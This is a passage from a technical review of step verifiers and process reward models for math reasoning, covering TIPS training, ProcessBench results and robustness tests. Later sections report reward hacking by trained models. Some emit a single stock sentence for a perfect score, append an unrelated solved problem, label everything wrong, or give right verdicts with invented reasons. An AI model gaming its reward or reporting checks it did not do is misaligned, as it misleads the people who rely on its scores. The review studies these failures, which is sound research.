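Some models can do this without training. In one of the paper's examples, a solution must evaluate 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. It answers 1, citing the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model, accepts the first step, which only states that the exponent is a huge positive integer. It then writes that the solution has confused the base with the exponent, and marks the remaining steps invalid. Finding this mistake also lets it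 judge that the answer is wrong.

Training is meant to make such checks more common. It uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes several assessments of each solution, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. The advantage of an assessment is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a solution's answer is wrong, and six of its eight assessments have the correct verdict. Those six have an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the other two have −0.75. Training then makes every token of the six more likely, including their reasoning and step marks, and every token of the other two less likely.

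An assessment that finds the true error gets the same reward of 0.25 as one that blames a valid step, provided both conclude that the answer is wrong. The argument for TIPS is that if finding the real error leads to the right verdict more often, training on many solutions will, on average, reinforce careful checks.

The reward doesn't require the step marks to agree with the verdict either. A model can mark "there are 2 days in a day" as invalid, accept the correct answer of 12 masks, and receive the full reward. A verifier built on the product rule can't do this, because marking any step invalid makes it predict a wrong answer. In practice, though, a model that marks the step invalid may well reject the answer too, and training would then make that assessment less likely.

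### Gains in finding errors

Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems in a single pass of about 100 updates. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench. The "thinking" version of the model reasons at length before it answers, and the last row shows a much larger PRM trained on sampled and model-judged step labels.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
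|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, untrained | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, untrained | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The trained thinking model also beat two much larger models that were only prompted to judge, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but not o1-mini (87.9).

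The trained model's score of 80.0 on Omni-MATH is the most informative, because it exceeds 79.4, the highest score possible there for a verifier that accepts every solution with a right answer. The model must therefore have located errors in some solutions with right answers, which a verifier that only checked answers could not do. Since it surely missed some errors in other solutions, it probably located a good many in these.

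Training helped much less with choosing among solutions. In best-of-8 selection over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.8% for the first model and from 72.8% to 73.3% for the thinking model. A perfect selector would have scored 78.1%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight candidates was right.

For agents, which work through a task by calling tools over many turns, Fan and colleagues trained on 2,905 runs labelled by whether the task succeeded. They then measured how often each verifier found the first error on the AgentProcessBench benchmark.

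| Verifier | Untrained | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The gains were smaller and less even. On one of the benchmark's four parts, the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 53.6%. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail because they left something out, such as gathering enough evidence. If every step they took was reasonable, the label "failed" doesn't point to an invalid step. A wrong answer in mathematics almost always means that some step is wrong, but a failed agent task is much weaker evidence of that.

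### What a right verdict implies about the steps

Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information, written I, measures how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given". The quantities are:

- R, the verifier's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything;
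- Z, the reasoning it writes;
- Y, the true labels of all the steps;
- D, the outcome label;
- P_e, the probability that the verdict on the final answer is wrong;
- H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

The proof first asks how much the written reasoning reveals about the outcome. By definition,

I(Z; D | R) = H(D | R) − H(D | R, Z).

The verdict depends only on R and Z, so someone who knows both is at most as uncertain about the outcome as someone who knows only the verdict. For that second person, the one open question is whether the verdict is wrong, and the uncertainty about this is at most H_b(P_e). Therefore

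I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e).

The proof then moves from the outcome to the steps. We can count what Z reveals about Y and D together by starting with either one, and the totals must agree:

I(Z; Y | R) + I(Z; D | Y, R) = I(Z; D | R) + I(Z; Y | D, R).

The last term cannot be negative. The second term cannot exceed H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Dropping the last term, putting this maximum in place of the second, and using the first result gives

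I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

For example, suppose the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss before any reasoning, so H(D | R) = 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, H_b(P_e) is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would also leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, then the written reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

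A yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so it can give at most 1 bit of information about where the first error is, however long the solution. But in a ten-step solution, the first error can be in any step, or there may be none, and telling these eleven cases apart takes up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits.

Moreover, a bare verdict can supply all the information the theorem guarantees. Suppose the answer is right exactly when every step is valid, and Z is a single word, "right" or "wrong", which is always accurate. Both subtracted terms are then zero and the bound is 1 bit. The word conveys exactly 1 bit about the steps, namely whether any of them contains an error. If half of all ten-step solutions are sound and the first error in the others is equally likely to be in any step, it takes 2.66 bits to specify whether there is an error and where the first one is. The theorem guarantees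 none of the other 1.66 bits, which concern the error's location.

Another difficulty is what R means. The problem and the solution together already determine whether the answer is right, so H(D | R) is above zero only if R has lost some of that information. It could have if R is only the network's state at the last token. But a transformer can attend to its representations of the whole text as it writes. If R includes all of these, the written reasoning is sampled from a distribution that R determines, so it adds no information about the outcome and I(Z; D | R) is zero. Writing mostly gives the model more computation to work out the consequences of text it already has, and entropy doesn't measure that kind of progress.

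The three terms still help predict when the method should fail. The last is large for agents, where the step labels leave much of the outcome undecided. The first is small if a verifier can guess the outcome without reading the steps. Shi and Jin (2025) had to guard against this in *Heimdall*, where they used the same kind of reward to train a verifier that gives a verdict without marking steps. If every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, a verifier can earn full reward on them by recognising that the problem is hard. They removed problems whose sampled solutions were all wrong or all right, and training improved. Accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%.

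### Right verdicts from wrong checks

Uesato and colleagues' warning about right answers reached by luck also applies to the verifier, because its verdict is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Its written checks correspond to a solution's steps and its verdict to the final answer, and training rewards only the verdict.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin saw their verifier check solutions in two ways. Forward checking goes through the steps in order. Backward checking tests whether a conclusion fits the conditions of the problem, for example by substituting a root into an equation. A backward check is often the quickest way to reach a correct verdict, but it can skip the derivation entirely. In the tank example, confirming that a quarter of 64 is 16 shows that the answer is right without examining the crossed-out sixes.

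In the TIPS experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdict accuracy rose rapidly during training, while its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without checking it completely. A related model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning improved on both measures and then levelled off. The researchers recommend starting with models that already reason well in writing, and stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses get shorter. This stopping rule requires no step labels, although the researchers needed them to discover the problem.

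Two annotators with doctoral-level training also examined the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model had located the first error correctly in 47, and its explanation was also right in 38 of those. In the other nine, nearly a fifth of the 47, it gave a wrong or inadequate reason, which ProcessBench F1 doesn't penalise. The annotators didn't examine the untrained model's feedback, so we don't know whether training made the explanations better or worse.

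The model may have become better at checking steps simply because it became better at mathematics. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a copy of the same model to solve problems, with rewards for right answers. The table gives accuracy on the 2026 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
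| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| The same, trained to solve problems | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, trained with TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 |

Training on problems did not reproduce the effect, but it also barely improved the model's problem-solving. The model got about three more right answers in 120 attempts on AIME, and its accuracy on HMMT fell. We therefore can't use this control to judge how a real improvement in solving would affect checking. The TIPS run itself is stronger evidence, because the model's ability to find errors rose by 13.9 points while its problem-solving stayed level or declined.

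Another control removed the written reasoning. When the model had to output its marks directly, the same training raised F1 by only 0.7 points, and the verdicts got worse. The model gave almost the same output every time, and when all the assessments in a group reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is essential, but a simpler explanation is that writing at length produces the variety this kind of training needs, whether or not the text contains good checks.

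*RL Tango* (2025) had earlier used almost the same reward, plus a bonus for following the required format. It trained a verifier based on Qwen2.5-7B in alternation with the model whose solutions the verifier judged. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when prompted to judge. The researchers also tracked step accuracy during training on a toy task, joining the last letter of each word in a list, where a program can label every step. The verifier's step marks improved steadily, although only its verdicts earned rewards. The task is close to an ideal case because one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong.

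Early in training, that project's verifier also learned to earn rewards by calling every solution incorrect, since most of them were. If 90% of solutions are wrong, this gives the right verdict 90% of the time without any reading. Giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution fixed the problem.

A verifier can score proofs accurately while giving poor reasons for its scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match experts' scores for whole proofs. They point out that it can earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They then added a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. The second model both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so part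 of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses which that model rates highly. Still, the verifier could predict scores equally well with worse analyses, so a reward for scores alone would not have favoured the better ones.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, made a similar comparison on university-level proofs. Rewarding the verdict alone raised the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on valid and invalid proofs from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 69.0. The difference between the two rewards is small for a test of only 94 proofs. The benchmark shows more clearly how often a right verdict has a wrong reason. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or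 incomplete explanation.

Both projects used expert judgements of the whole proof. These give a verifier more information than labels based only on the final answer, because experts mark a proof with a fatal gap as wrong even if its conclusion is true.

Outside mathematics, rewarding the verdict can make the reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained models to say which of two responses people would prefer and to give reasons. They measured what share of the human annotators' reasons appeared in the model's list. Rewarding only the preference lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%, while also rewarding reasons that matched the annotators' raised it to 37.2%. Rewards for the preference were nearly identical in the two runs. After preference-only training, 62% of the listed reasons were praise for one response with no comparison to the other,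 up from 18%.

Wang and colleagues observe that careful checking of evidence did little to improve the reward, which may explain why the reasons got worse there while the step marks got better in TIPS. A vague impression is often enough to pick the preferred response, so training does little to reinforce more laborious checks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Models solving mathematics problems rarely reached right answers by invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. When choosing between two responses, however, even Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique at a rate of 26%, and one smaller model at a rate of 44%. The finding for mathematics fits the easier parts of ProcessBench better than the olympiad problems, where right answers often come from flawed solutions.

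A mathematics verifier falls between the two. Like a judge of preferences, it has only two possible verdicts, but guessing is right only about half the time on a balanced set of solutions, and finding an error is a good way to tell that an answer is wrong. However, a model that can easily solve the problem itself can do just as well by comparing its own answer with the solution's.

### What the outcome labels contributed

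The 3,200 outcome labels contain at most one bit each, or 400 bytes in total, which is too little information to learn what makes an algebraic step valid. The solutions contain far more information, but TIPS doesn't train the model to imitate them. The prompt defines a valid step, and the model's ability to apply that definition comes largely from its earlier training. The outcome labels can at most help select among ways of checking that the model already has.

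Other results support this. AutoPSV and the implicit PRM did far worse than TIPS with the same base model and the same number of outcome labels, so the difference must come from how each method uses what the model knows. The untrained thinking model solved 80% of the AIME problems, so it almost certainly knew enough arithmetic to check solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, yet it scored only 52.1 on them. It may have been too strict with correct solutions, or failed to report its findings in the required format. Training raised this score to 89.5, and much of that gain probably came from using knowledge the model already had.

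Gadetsky and colleagues went further and trained a PRM without labels for steps or final answers. They insert a plus or a minus after each step of a solution and use the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to these marks to score how plausible a proposed location for the first error is. For example, with every earlier step marked plus, the model might give a plus a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.2 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3.

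| Proposed first error | Probability of the marks |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.07 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.11 |

Choosing the most probable location, step 2, already gives a judge that needs no training. To improve on it, the researchers put about 13 solutions with their proposed marks one after another in a single text. The model's probabilities for later marks then depend on how the earlier solutions were marked, so marks that follow one consistent standard can score higher than haphazard ones. A PRM built from the same model is trained by reinforcement learning to propose marks with a high joint score. After training, it judges each solution separately.

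However, consistency alone can be misleading. If the earlier solutions are all marked as having their first error in step 1, or all marked as sound, the model learns to predict the same label for the next one, whatever it contains. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the solutions in a group have one of these two labels.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
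|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

With the unsupervised PRM, average ProcessBench F1 rose from about 37 to 48, a gain close to the 13.9 points that TIPS achieved with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The difference between the two gains doesn't measure the value of outcome labels, because the models differ and the unsupervised PRM writes no reasoning. But a gain of about 11 points evidently doesn't require checking any answers.

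In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, and a PRM of the same design trained on human step labels averaged 60.0%. All ten verifiers in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this result is weak evidence about the labels. The two PRMs differed more when their scores were used as rewards for training. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed within 50 updates when trained with the human-labelled PRM, but training with the unsupervised PRM ran to the end. A general-purpose model of the same size eventually exploited both. It learned to write almost nothing when the human-labelled PRM supplied the reward, and to stop after a single sensible step when the unsupervised one did. Any verifier that judges validity should score such a step highly, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

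Gadetsky and colleagues show that a model can be trained on its own judgements, but this kind of training can only make those judgements more consistent. If a model consistently accepts division by x without a check that x is nonzero, such training will reinforce the error. Outcome labels could correct it, because solutions that make this mistake would repeatedly be marked wrong. Neither study tests whether TIPS corrects errors in this way.

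Fan and colleagues do not report two training runs that would help show how much the labels matter. One would shuffle the outcome labels among the solutions to test whether F1 still rises when the rewards contain no information about correctness. The other would reward each assessment for agreeing with the majority verdict of its group, which requires no reference answers.

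## Tests for reliance on surface features

A high score on ordinary solutions can't show whether a verifier checks the steps or reacts to surface features that tend to accompany errors, such as length, phrasing or format. *RRM* (2024), a paper on reward models trained on human preferences, gives the example that if the preferred response is the longer one 80% of the time, a program that only counts tokens will be right 80% of the time. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can locate the first error in a solution, but it has the same weakness because models wrote its solutions in their usual style. If models become wordy or hesitant where they go wrong, a verifier can find many first errors by detecting those changes in style.

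More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the feature and the error keep occurring together. Cases where the answer is right but the derivation is unsound, or the reverse, can also be rare. They were rare in the mathematics tests of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where a verifier that looked only at answers would have done only slightly worse.

Researchers therefore change the data on purpose, so that the feature and the error come apart.

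| Change | Verifier that checks steps | Verifier that relies on surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Make a harmless phrase predict the outcome in training, then reverse the link at test time | Ignores the phrase | Follows the phrase |
| Insert an error and keep the style | Score falls | Score stays |
| Swap the question or change its numbers | Score falls | Score stays |
| Rephrase valid steps | Score stays | Score changes |

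Testing whether a verifier relies on surface features requires more than one kind of edit. A verifier that gives every step the same score passes the rephrasing test, and one that gives a lower score to any edited text passes the test with inserted errors.

### A false signal that reverses at test time

The clearest example of the first design comes from multiple-instance learning. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) built artificial bags of random 16-number vectors. Every bag contains uninformative background vectors. Positive bags also contain one to four vectors of two slightly unusual kinds, which make the bag positive. The researchers then planted a vector whose numbers are all close to −10, far from all the other vectors.

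| | Negative bags | Positive bags |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Background, planted vector | Background, true signal |
| Test | Background | Background, true signal, planted vector |

Two rules fit the training bags perfectly. Under the true rule, a bag is positive if it contains the true signal, and under the false rule, it is positive if the planted vector is missing. The false rule is easier to learn, but it violates the standard multiple-instance assumption that only the presence of something can make a bag positive.

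Raff and Holt measure performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive bag gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At test time, the true rule has an AUC of 1 and the false rule has an AUC of 0. A method fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training but below 0.5 at test, because it has then learned something that tends to rank negative test bags above positive ones. They trained each neural network on 100,000 bags.

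| Method | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Raff and Holt count the last five, all popular methods, as failures. Four of them learned the false rule completely. The fifth, the Hopfield network, doesn't meet the definition of failure because its training AUC was also below 0.5, and it seems to have learned nothing.

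mi-Net scores each instance separately and gives the bag the highest score. Adding an instance can't lower the maximum, so the planted vector can't make a bag look negative, and mi-Net has to find the true signal. MI-Net combines the features of all instances before scoring, so it can respond to the absence of an instance.

A step verifier that scores prefixes doesn't have mi-Net's protection, even if it uses the highest error score as its prediction for the solution. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the verifier can fit every outcome label in training by flagging the final line whenever a planted phrase has not appeared earlier.

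### Why passing proves little

SIL, an older method, gives every instance its bag's label, much as Uesato and colleagues' ORM gives every step its solution's outcome label. SIL ignores the standard multiple-instance assumption by design, yet it passed with a test AUC of 0.998. Raff and Holt therefore compare their tests to software unit tests, which can reveal a fault but can't prove that a program is correct.

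Each test also detects only the shortcut that someone thought to plant. In a second test, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of signal. There mi-Net's AUC fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000 at test, while attention pooling scored 1.000 on both. (Nobody designed mi-Net for that task, so the failure isn't a fault in its intended use.)

For reasoning, the larger gap is that these tests score only the bags, not the instances in them. A method could pass by recognising one positive vector in each bag and missing the others. An equivalent verifier would correctly predict whether each solution fails but might place the error in the wrong step.

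### Building the test for a step verifier

One could adapt the design by taking solutions with both outcome and step labels and choosing a harmless line, such as "Let us set out the working clearly". In the training set, the line goes at a random position in every solution with a right answer and in none with a wrong answer. In the test set, it goes only in solutions with wrong answers. The AUC of a verifier that learned to look for the line would drop from near 1 to near 0.

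The test should also measure how often the verifier finds the first error. A control run would add the line to half the solutions of each kind, to check that the extra text does no harm by itself. Varying how reliably the line predicts the answer would also help. Raff and Holt's networks were trained from scratch, but a language model has already learned some mathematics and might come to rely on a signal that always works but not on one that works 70% of the time.

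A fair comparison of outcome labels and step labels requires a second planted feature. The line above fits outcome labels perfectly, but it conflicts with step labels, which mark the opening steps of many failed solutions as valid even though the line is missing. The test would therefore be easier for a PRM trained on step labels. To test that PRM equally hard, one could start every valid training step, but no invalid one, with "Clearly", then reverse the pattern at test time.

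Another option is to use examples whose surface features don't help the verifier predict the label. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does this for logic problems by building pairs with opposite labels and nearly the same surface statistics, such as token counts. For a step verifier, a pair might be "2x = 6, so x = 3" and "2x = 6, so x = 2". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes generating hard cases automatically by rewarding a model for turning valid steps into invalid ones that the PRM still accepts.

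Nobody appears to have published the reversal test for a step verifier. Existing tests change the input to a verifier that has already been trained.

### Removing or swapping the question

A verifier that checks whether a solution answers the question should need to see the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with several verifiers, including an ORM trained on outcome labels and a PRM trained on sampled step labels. Judging by their names, the two share a base model and a source of solutions. Each verifier picked one of eight solutions by a small model that solves 24.8% of the problems in a single attempt. The table shows the average accuracy over four benchmarks.

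| What the verifier read | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and whole solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

With the question removed, the ORM kept 7.4 points of its 10.4-point gain and the PRM kept 6.3 of 8.2. Xu and colleagues conclude that such verifiers judge whether a solution is coherent without understanding the problem.

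The results don't require that conclusion. Solutions usually restate the numbers they use, so even without seeing the question, a careful reader could find a false multiplication or guess what was asked. A perfect verifier would also fall to about 24% when given the wrong question, because none of the eight candidates solves the substituted problem. It would reject them all and have no basis for choosing. The fall does show that both verifiers use the question when they have one.

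The fourth row is more informative because removing the second half of a solution also removes its final answer. The ORM still gained 7.8 points, so it can't have been selecting solutions only by comparing answers. Its scores must have depended on something useful in the opening steps, but the test doesn't show whether that was the steps' validity or their style.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each change shifted the scores of a different verifier, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems, and removing the question had the smallest. They report only the size of each score shift, not its direction, so their results don't distinguish a justified fall from an unjustified rise.

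### Rephrasing, padding and reordering

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions. They report the average change in score, including its direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned from sampled labels that a model judge had filtered, and they describe Skywork's PRM as an estimator of success probability.

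| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Needless words added | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either verifier. They responded differently to an added assumption, and the difference matches what each one estimates. The paper's example adds a sentence to a solution about remainders, assuming that two numbers, a and b, are both above 20. Nothing supports this assumption, so a verifier that judges validity should lower its score, but the rest of the calculation is unchanged, so a verifier that estimates the chance of success has no reason to. Skywork's small response to changed numbers is harder to justify, because the old solution no longer answers the question.

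Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen verifier, whose score fell by about 0.8 when they broke the logic but hardly moved when they changed only the style. They also swapped whole questions, but their text and table are inconsistent about which verifier penalised this more.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to form. The study took 4,687 solutions, about half with a deliberately inserted error, and tested three changes meant to preserve correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, or inserting words such as "clearly". The table gives the correlation between a verifier's score and the correctness of the final answer, calculated from the drops the paper reports.

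| Verifier | Labels | Original | Padded | Reordered | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled, filtered by a judge | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge | None | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Math-Shepherd beat the untrained judge on the original solutions but did worse after padding or reordering. Padding also raised the Qwen verifier's score by more than 10% for nearly half the solutions.

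Part of this comes from how one combines the step scores. If a solution's score is the average of k step scores, adding m restatements changes it by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the restatements − average score of the original steps),

provided the original steps keep their scores. Two restatements scored 0.9, added to eight steps that average 0.6, raise the total to 0.66. A verifier can be right that a restatement is valid and still reward padding when someone averages its scores. Taking the lowest score would remove this incentive.

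Reordering the steps of a solution can change its average step score even if the scorer estimates the chance of success perfectly. Suppose a hard step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and a routine step does not change it. The scores are 0.9 and 0.9 if the hard step comes first, but 0.5 and 0.9 if it comes second. The average drops from 0.9 to 0.7, although both orders are valid and all four scores are accurate.

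Annotators checked 500 altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones had become invalid, so those solutions deserved lower scores. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that they checked too few solutions by hand, and that they tested only mathematics and only simple changes that were not tuned to fool a particular verifier.

### Errors in otherwise convincing solutions

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts with correct solutions from the data that Lightman and colleagues collected. GPT-4o rewrote them to contain particular kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a false statement made with great confidence. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct. The benchmark's score combines F1 for valid and invalid steps. Random guessing scores 50, and people score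 83.8.

| Verifier | Labels | PRMBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled | 47.0 | 74.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Sampled | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | Human | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled, filtered by a judge | 65.5 | 73.4 |

Math-Shepherd scored below chance at judging steps but ranked second of seven verifiers at choosing solutions. RLHFlow's verifier accepted 95% of the valid steps but caught only 13% of the invalid ones. On ProcessBench, verifiers were also better at choosing solutions than at locating errors.

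The benchmark also counts redundant steps as flaws, although a redundant step can be valid. This alone doesn't explain Math-Shepherd's poor result, because it scored 45.7 on the categories that concern false or contradictory statements, compared with 71.0 for the Qwen verifier.

The human-labelled verifier did barely better than chance, even though the benchmark's solutions came from the data set the verifier is named after. Human labels don't guarantee a good verifier, but the low score may reflect the base model, Llemma, more than the labels. Llemma is an older model, and when Zhang and colleagues held the base model fixed, human labels gave the best error detection on ProcessBench.

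Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made the test harder for judges that can solve the problem themselves by using flawed solutions that all keep the right answer. To create the flaws, they removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded these solutions after seeing six graded examples.

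The models correctly graded at least 90.5% of sound solutions and at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. For flawed solutions with right answers, accuracy ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. One problem was to find how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution had the right answer, 20, but contained a reference to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of a derivation. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

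These models often solved the problem first and then looked for the same answer. To test whether the answer influenced the verdict, Sun and colleagues took open-weight models and replaced the internal activations that came from the right answer with those from a wrong one. A substantial share of verdicts flipped. This result is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because the replacement directly changes the suspected cause.

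Some of the flaws are debatable, though. Every model did poorly on deleted steps, but people were also close to chance, and readers can disagree about which steps a solution may skip. Across all four kinds of flaw, 195 people averaged 74.5% accuracy, only about six points below their accuracy at solving problems, but they saw only grade-school problems.

Sun and colleagues suggest that training on right answers teaches models to confirm answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to judge individual steps, failed in similar ways.

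### Training a model against the score

Reinforcement learning against a verifier can reveal the verifier's weaknesses without anyone having to guess them. The model writes many solutions and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so a feature that rarely misleads the verifier on ordinary solutions can end up in most of the model's solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, the model's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its share of correct answers never passed 4%. They then had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

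| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain (43%), so that part depended on wording. The paper calls the other 57% "content", but accuracy stayed near zero, so the remaining gain did not reflect correctness either. Ordinary rephrasing had lowered the score from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02, so training evidently produced phrases that affect the score far more than usual.

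The Qwen verifier failed differently. Within 100 updates, the model trained on its scores learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned a perfect score without answering any problem correctly. That sentence contains no error, so the result is weak evidence about reliance on surface features. The model could also almost never solve the problems used in the experiment, so it had little chance to raise its score through correct solutions. A more capable model might have improved under the same rewards.

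*ScalePRM* (2025) reports another exploit, in which the model attempted the problem, then appended a different problem with a finished solution, and received full reward from the verifier. With two process verifiers, training reward became perfect within 50 to 100 updates, while benchmark accuracy fell to almost zero. With an outcome reward model (ORM), training also collapsed, but not until about update 400. None of the three verifiers had been trained on reference answers. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented the exploit. Training with the best process verifier then produced a better model than training with checks against the reference answers.

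### Are outcome labels to blame?

Most of the verifiers that failed these tests had learned from outcome or sampled labels, which fits the view that verifiers learn correlated features from such labels. But one verifier trained on human labels did little better than chance on PRMBench, and another, the human-labelled PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues, was easy to exploit. Training on its rewards made a seven-billion-parameter model collapse almost at once and a smaller model collapse after several hundred updates. The smaller model trained to the end with their unlabelled PRM, which had the same design and learned from the same solutions.

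With the smaller model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 47.3% using the unlabelled PRM, 45.8% using the human-labelled PRM just before it collapsed, and 43.2% using rewards based on the final answer. The labels may not explain the difference in robustness, because one PRM was trained with ordinary supervised learning and the other with reinforcement learning. The comparison also did not include a PRM trained on outcome labels.

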